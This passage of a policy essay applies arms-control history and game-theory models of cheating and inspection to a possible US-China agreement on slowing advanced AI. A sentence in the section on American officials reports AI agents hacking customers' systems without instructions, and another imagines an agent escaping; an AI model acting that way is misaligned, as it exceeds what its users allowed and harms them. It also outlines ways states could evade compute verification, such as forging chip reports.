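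Dangerous incidents became less common after the agreement, and the annual meetings continued even when relations were poor in the early 1980s. The general improvement in relations in 1972 may explain part of the early decline in incidents, and the navies might have become more careful after the collisions even without an agreement. The continued meetings are better evidence that the agreement had an effect, because relations had worsened again by then.

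The rules were weakest where the governments disagreed about something other than safety. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Rules of conduct can prevent collisions that nobody wants, but they protect less well when one government decides a collision would serve its purpose.

### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

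A state can benefit from improving its rival's precautions, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. Locks on Soviet warheads made the United States safer without helping the Soviet Union win a war. The United States did not need to trust Soviet intentions in general, since even a hostile Soviet leader would want to keep control of his own weapons.

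After the Americans shared the idea, Soviet designers knew that such locks were workable and roughly how they worked. It is less clear how much this improved Soviet safety. The Soviet leadership was already determined to keep nuclear weapons under tight political control, partly because it distrusted its own officers, and might have developed similar devices without help.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later American dealings with China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that how easily states can share a safety method depends on how complex it is. Engineers can describe a simple device in general terms, but to share a sophisticated one they often have to work with the people who will use it. That requires trust between technical experts and brings foreigners closer to military secrets. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust in the 1990s and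 cooperated extensively. The United States did not share its locks with China. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories were weaker and broke down amid accusations of espionage.

Politics may explain much of this difference. Russia in the 1990s was a weakened former enemy that wanted American money, whereas many in Washington already saw China as a future rival. But Ding still identifies a practical obstacle, which is that two governments may both want safer systems but lack the working relationships needed to build them. Sharing a method also does not reveal whether the other side uses it. The Americans could explain how to lock a warhead, but they could not look inside Soviet warheads to check for locks.

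## Checking compliance and the risk of cheating

Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still fail to agree, because neither can see whether the other is keeping its word. An agreement can also make cheating more tempting. In the earlier RAND example, a country that held back while its rival raced still had a 30 per cent chance of building AGI first. If it trusted an agreement and noticed the cheating too late, that chance might fall to 10 per cent, which would raise the temptation gain, *T*, from 1.6 to 3.2. A shared loss of 3 would then be too small to make restraint worthwhile.

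### How likely detection has to be

Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating if nobody notices, *L* what it loses if its rival catches it, and *d* the chance that the rival does so in time. Cheating yields (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average, so the state should expect to lose by cheating if *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| Gain from cheating (*G*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of detection needed |
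|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 54 | 54 | 50% |

A breach discovered too late counts as undetected. A shared danger adds to *L*, because a breach may restart a race that threatens the cheat as well. But the race also threatens the victim, so the cheat may doubt that the victim would abandon the agreement. Threats of penalties that mainly hurt the cheat, such as trade sanctions, are more credible.

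### Inspections that reveal too much

A state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that few states allow this because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to attack the country or overthrow its government. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

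In their model, a host state might arm in secret, and a monitor tries to detect it. Each round, the host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons, which may take several attempts to acquire. If the monitor detects an attempt, the agreement ends. The monitor can also turn to war, sanctions or an arms build-up, all of which the model treats as costly conflict.

In an invented example, the two are disputing something worth 1 a round, and a payoff next round counts for 90 per cent of one now, so the whole dispute is worth 10. Conflict is worth 6 to the monitor and 3 to the host, and destroys the remaining 1. The host can give up 0.2 for a 20 per cent chance of acquiring weapons that would raise its payoff to 8. By the model's formula, an agreement without inspections deters the host only if the monitor would detect at least 72 per cent of attempts. If the chance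 of acquiring the weapons were 10 per cent, detecting 20 per cent of attempts would be enough.

Inspections improve detection, but they also raise the value of conflict to the monitor, in this example at the host's expense.

| Inspections | Attempts detected | Value of conflict to the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6 | No agreement, because the host would cheat |
| Limited | 80% | 6.2 | Agreement |
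| Anywhere, at any time | 99% | 6.5 | No agreement, because the host would be too exposed |

In the last row, the monitor could attack next round, which is worth 5.85 today, and the host could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth 3.4. Each state must expect at least that much from keeping the agreement. Together they need 9.25, but all future rounds are worth only 9. Limited inspections reduce the monitor's figure to 5.58, which brings the total to 8.98, just under the 9 available.

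If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the states could always reach an agreement, however large the gain from a successful breach. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be no better off than one that armed openly, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

In the model, monitoring sometimes misses a breach but never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that one state in 20 cheats, and that inspectors accuse 80 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest states. Only about 30 per cent of their accusations would then be true, so a government that punished every accused state would mostly punish states that had complied.

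Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him and had hidden the programmes. Saddam had reason to be afraid, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

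Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, where civilian factories and reservists made cheating easy to hide. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how little Britain had in its stores, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

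The treaty on medium-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 is an example of how rivals can check compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

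The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off was not necessarily the main cause of all of them. Politics also mattered, as Soviet leaders did not decide that inspections were tolerable until after Gorbachev came to power. Vaynman gives such changes more weight in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*. According to New Books Network, the book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

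### Technologies with civilian uses

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy depend on the technology. A rival needs closer inspections when the uses look alike, and those inspections reveal more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

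| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on spies or restricted inspections |
| Uses are hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but someone who visits a power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Limits on anti-satellite weapons are harder to check, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons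 failed.

Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the missile limits of 1972, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles themselves, which by then sat in underground silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. The difference matters for AI because better sensors help only if there is something distinctive to see.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the dead zone, where technologies have many uses that look alike. They suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for a catastrophe. Their forecast is about military uses of AI, which may differ from civilian ones only in their software. Training the most powerful models, however, requires large numbers of specialised chips, which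 are easier to observe than software.

### What a good record of compliance proves

Most states keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. Scholars of the "managerial school", including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, conclude that states rarely cheat deliberately. They blame most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommend helping states comply and increasing openness rather than imposing penalties.

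Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after losing three quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply because their treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. For example, SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

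Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the change it requires, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model of a tariff agreement, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They also question the depth of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Barrett and Dannenberg cite for its trade penalties. In earlier work, Barrett himself suggested that the protocol might have achieved little more than countries would have done without it.

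Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This is some evidence of a link, but it does not prove that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible, since governments might add penalties to the treaties they care about most.

The main reply is that a treaty can attract states that already mean to comply and still hold them to it later. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, defend this view using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Simmons had estimated that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, adjusted for the kinds of country that sign and estimated 13 percentage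 points. Simmons and Hopkins found that most of the gap between the estimates came from other statistical choices. Even von Stein's lower estimate implies that the treaty had some effect, but a payments rule is a weak guide to arms races. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are closer to the subject but reached conflicting results.

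The naval treaty that Coe and Vaynman count as a success was also among the most frequently violated. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Coe and Vaynman consider small excesses marginal because spies would have noticed large ones. But Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of or suspected. If a state loses nothing when its rival catches it cheating, *L* is zero, and the reason to cheat disappears only if detection is certain.

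An agreement to stop training more powerful AI would be far deeper than SALT II, so states' good record of complying with shallow treaties is weak evidence about whether they would keep it.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. On 14 June its delegate to a new United Nations commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. According to a US Department of Energy history on OSTI, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would simply prohibit the weapons.

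The two sides disagreed about what should come first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each following a stage of international control, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before anything else. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that the United States would have given up its last bombs only once no other state could build one. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while its rival was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

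Both governments knew the danger, but an outcome that both prefer is not enough if the steps towards it leave one of them exposed. However, in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to accept any arrangement that left him without one. If so, the two were in deadlock, and the argument about which steps should come first gave each a respectable reason to refuse. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw the more hopeful lesson that even radical plans for international control can win broad support.

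### Why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people all over the world, including in the testing countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a complete ban on tests in 1958. They could detect explosions in the air from a great distance, but a small underground test might look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while Khrushchev, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered three.

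Neither seven inspections a year nor three would have deterred much by itself. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Seven visits would give them a 7 per cent chance of finding the test, which would deter it only if the penalty were more than 13 times the gain. With three visits, the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the gain. In practice, inspectors would have improved their chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

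The three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where compliance could be checked without inspectors. The shared danger of fallout was enough to produce this agreement, but it did not end the competition. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, almost all of them underground. Fear of accidental war may have been a weaker motive for restraint than one might expect. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more willing to limit weapons.

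### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, so biological weapons are a clear example of a shared danger. The United States abandoned its programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and possession of these weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

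The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it within a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

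This weakens Abraham and colleagues' use of the treaty as an example of adversaries moving towards restraint. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and saw limited military value in biological ones. Soviet leaders saw more value in them and had little fear of being caught. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later defected, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could correct such a belief.

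Later attempts to add inspections ran into both problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

### What governments could check for advanced AI

AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and satellites can detect it during construction. But a site with 1,000 of these chips needs only a megawatt or two and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding hidden data centres.

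Governments would also need to know how operators use their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training while letting existing services such as ChatGPT continue. Operators would declare what their chips were doing. Limiting the connections between chips would help separate the two uses, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while much smaller groups can answer users' questions. Monitors outside a data centre could check its power use, heat and network traffic.

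Some of these methods work already, but others exist only on paper or in small experiments.

| Method | What it could reveal | What exists now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and heat | Large data centres | Working technology | Misses small sites and reveals little about the work inside |
| International chip register | Who holds how many chips | A proposal | Chips already sold or smuggled |
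| Signed reports from chips | Which software is running | A feature of some commercial chips | The state under inspection controls the hardware |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether a site could train a large model | A proposal | Training methods that need less communication |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether an operator's declarations are true | Small experiments | Finds nothing on undeclared chips |

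Signed reports are the most developed way to look inside a data centre without sending anyone in, but they are not yet secure against a state. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the reports with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government inspecting its rival has to assume the rival has such access.

A facility that both sides trusted could ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, much as the missile sensor did. It would rerun randomly chosen samples of an operator's declared work and report only whether the results matched. If 1 per cent of the declared work were false, 300 samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. Nobody has yet built such a facility for two rival states. Counting chips also reveals less than reading a company's code, so the trade-off should be milder for a limit on computing power than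 for rules about what a model may do.

### Better algorithms and hidden models

Any limit on chips or computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips and a state has hidden 20,000. At that rate, the hidden chips would be enough after about 19 months. AI systems that do research could shorten this time, while an agreement that also restricted experiments could lengthen it.

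New training methods also make cheating harder to recognise. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual. If this works for the largest models, limits on connections between chips will be less effective. Developers now also train models by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding good answers. Much of the computing goes into producing those answers, and from outside this looks like serving customers.

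Trained models are even harder to control. A model is a file that fits on a few disks, so inspectors could never be sure that a state had destroyed every copy. Testing public products also would not reveal a stronger model that a company kept for its own use. Fudenberg and Koh's proposal to put outside evaluators inside companies would help detect such models, but it would also give a rival's inspectors access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

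War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's work to AI but warns that the comparison with nuclear arms control is limited. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, whereas an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. In that case *G* would be enormous, and even a 90 per cent chance of detection might not deter a breach.

Setting the limit well below the danger point would give inspectors more time, because a cheat would have further to go. But the margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If the limit were one tenth of the computing power now needed for a dangerous system, the margin would be gone in a little over two years at the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

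## How the argument fits the United States and China

The United States and China have made a few commitments on AI since 2024. None of them requires either country to slow down, and none would need inspectors. They still give some evidence of what each government fears and wants, and therefore of which agreements it might keep.

### From Geneva to Busan

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the meeting as a matter of national security and risk management, while Beijing saw it more as one part of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on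 climate.

A government can suspend talks when the wider relationship worsens. China suspended climate talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. If Beijing treats an AI dialogue the same way, it could stop during a crisis, when it would be most useful.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. It required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch missiles by itself, and neither can check whether the other complies.

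Official AI talks then lapsed. A May 2026 newspaper report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, quotes someone who urged Trump's incoming team to continue them and found little interest. The deal Trump and Xi made in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 covered fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI only as one of several areas where the countries might cooperate.

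### A dialogue and an incident channel

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes alarm in both capitals and quiet discussions about an emergency channer before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade negotiators took over most of the coordination, which an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed to their frequent contact with each other. The analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards trade-related questions such as export controls.

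Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
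| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept the ordinary term. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not confined to systems far beyond human ability. The difference in terms is harmless for now, but it could cause trouble if the governments ever wrote rules, because one government might apply a limit on "super intelligence" to today's chatbots and the other only to future systems.

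Both accounts refer to a "next" meeting, although neither government had announced a first one. The first may have been the trade consultations a few days before the summit, where the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A larger gap is in the incident channel, where, as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

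On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

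### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Officials had discussed making AI cooperation one of the results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Afterwards, the participants gave three different accounts of the outcome.

Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report mentions no agreement on military AI, only that Xi called for coordination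 against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

As of early December, there appears to be no public record of the dialogue meeting in November. Bessent had said that the summit would advance it, but neither Xinhua's account nor the reports of his later remarks mention a session. The two governments did hold the first meeting of their new Board of Trade, by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI teams may have met privately. If they did not, the delay suggests that AI safety ranked below tariffs. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

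### What each government says about the danger

The argument for agreement holds only if both governments believe that a disaster would hit them both and that racing makes one more likely. Chinese leaders state the danger more consistently than American leaders do. Xi called for human control of AI in September and November. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the Washington summit that the two countries would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026). China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists loss of human control and help with making weapons among the risks.

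Chinese policy is less cautious than these statements. Companies must register public chatbots and assess their security, but many of these rules concern political content. The government's AI Plus plan, from August 2025, aims for more than 90 per cent of the country to use AI devices and agents by 2030. No public evidence suggests that Beijing has asked any developer to slow down for safety reasons.

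Officials in Washington contradict each other. Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Yet Bessent speaks of shared risks, and in June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Pressure for more oversight grew in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without instructions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

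Officials in both countries therefore acknowledge that accidents and misuse are risks, but seldom say that the race itself makes them more likely. Bessent has even argued the reverse, telling CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. This resembles Tan's "saviour premium", in which a state speeds up as the danger grows because it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

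Neither government can be confident of what the other believes. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. If a government thinks its rival's warnings are a tactic, further warnings will tell it little about what the rival believes.

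### How large each thinks the prize is

Trump has made clear that he values being ahead in AI. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because it would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium or heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

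Taken literally, these remarks describe deadlock, where a treaty to slow down offers no mutual gain. A president who thought the danger was a hoax would see racing as the best choice, and Beijing would then gain little by holding back alone.

There are reasons not to take Trump's remarks literally. He was speaking to an American audience weeks before the midterm elections, and within two months he had gone from wanting no new guardrails to accepting undefined minimum ones. But on the day he accepted them, he also rejected strong regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He has moved towards talking about the danger, but has shown no sign yet that he would give up any of the American lead to reduce it.

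China's view of the prize is harder to judge. The AI Plus plan aims to spread the use of AI, which a country can do even if another country invents the best models first. If Beijing thinks second place is nearly as good as first, its temptation gain in the RAND model is small, and it could be in an assurance game while Washington is not. But China is also spending heavily on its own chips, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, so it at least wants to avoid depending on the United States.

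### The gap in chips and in models

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

Chinese and American AI models are much closer in capability than the two countries' data centres are in computing power. China's best models trail the strongest public American ones by months. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated in 2024, better algorithms alone would take about two and a half years to make up for a fourteenfold shortage of computing power, so Chinese developers must have other ways to keep up, such as combining several sites, renting chips abroad and learning from American models. The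 true gap between the models may also be wider than it looks, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

In theory, a lead this clear should make it easier for the leader to show restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with a capability gap of 0.4 (twice that in the earlier example) and the other settings unchanged, the leader wins 98 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. It would pause if losing control were any worse than a safe defeat, whether or not its rival paused. The laggard would keep racing unless the cost of losing control, *C*, exceeded about 4.1.

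Bessent reasoned partly this way in May, when he said the United States could hold AI talks with China because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Trump draws the opposite conclusion, that restraint would waste the lead. One explanation is that he sees little danger. Another is that a real rival would use a pause to catch up, whereas the model keeps the gap fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a follower does catch up, a leader may slow down only because it expects the follower to stop at parity, which no Chinese official has publicly promised to do.

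China has reason to object to a freeze, as trailing states usually do, because it would preserve the American advantage. Export controls strengthen that objection. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such controls let Washington slow its rival without slowing itself, which gives it less reason to bargain. They also make an American proposal for mutual restraint look like another attempt to hold China back.

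### What each side can see

An outside research group was able to estimate the capacity of Horinger, so the two governments can presumably find each other's largest sites. Chips are becoming harder to count because American sales records do not cover the ones Huawei makes, and Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it could buy with a licence.

The United States can learn more about China's released AI models than China can learn about America's. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, so American researchers can test them thoroughly. The strongest American models are available only through their makers' services.

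Each country's unreleased models are hidden from the other. The exchange Bessent described concerns methods for testing models. Neither government would learn from those methods how far the other's developers had got, so sharing them would do little to shorten the detection lag.

The incident channel has a similar limit, because it carries only what the sender chooses to report. A government might hesitate to admit that an AI agent had escaped, since that would reveal both a failure and a capability. The other side might also not answer, as when the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications. These may matter as much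 as the AI channel if an accident looks like an attack.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on the same scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had used talks in July to defend distillation as a standard technique.

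This is fairly weak evidence that China would cheat on an AI treaty, although people who distrust China cite it as such. If the accusations are right, the companies broke other companies' terms of service, but no agreement between the governments covered what they did. It does show that the two governments disagree about what counts as theft, and that American companies could not prevent large-scale copying of their models even though they were watching for it.

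The dispute also matters for what China could do during an American slowdown. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese developers would have less to learn from when American ones slowed down, and would struggle to pull ahead. In the earlier RAND example, holding back while a rival races lowers a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 30 per cent, which reduces its expected payoff by 1.6. If a rival that mostly copied could lower that chance only to 45 per cent, the expected payoff would fall by 0.4. Those who think China depends on distillation therefore have less reason to fear a pause than those who think it would innovate without American help.

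### Other countries and open-weight models

Two governments cannot recall a model by agreement once people have downloaded it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October, and Amazon released an open-weight model in December.

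These models matter most for misuse, because a terrorist can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. The Wire China lists non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools among the topics that American media expected at the May summit, along with unexpected AI behaviour and autonomous weapons. But China's AI industry gains much of its influence abroad by giving models away, so for Beijing *T* would be far higher for strict rules on releasing weights than for other safeguards against misuse, where it is near zero.

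Third parties are less able to undermine a slowdown at the frontier, at least for a while. Few organisations outside the two countries have enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and many developers behind the frontier learn from those at it. Suppose the shared loss is 3 and *T* is 1.6. If other developers would cause part of that loss whatever the two governments did, restraint would avert only the rest, and it would stop being worthwhile once their part passed 47 per cent. Other developers seem unlikely to pass that threshold during an agreement lasting a year or two. They seem more likely to pass it under a permanent one, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling.

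### Proposals for what to do next

MacCarthy and Schonander's suggestion of a modest technical exchange has a close counterpart in China. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She recommends exchanges on how to evaluate safety, joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents, work on common terms, and a way to report real incidents. It is mildly encouraging that American and Chinese specialists arrived at such similar lists, though neither list addresses the question of speed.

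In August 2026, Greminger made the simplest form of the argument for agreement, that self-preservation can be a sufficient motive for cooperation. The argument's weakness at present is that self-preservation motivates a government only if it believes it is in danger.

Dario Amodei's call in September to pace frontier development goes further than any of these. He told the UN Security Council that month that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Anthropic repeated the warning in the prospectus for its share sale, where a company has legal reasons to list every risk. Critics can also point out that a leading company might benefit if everyone slowed down. The companies would also have trouble arranging a slowdown on their own. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public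 support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors.

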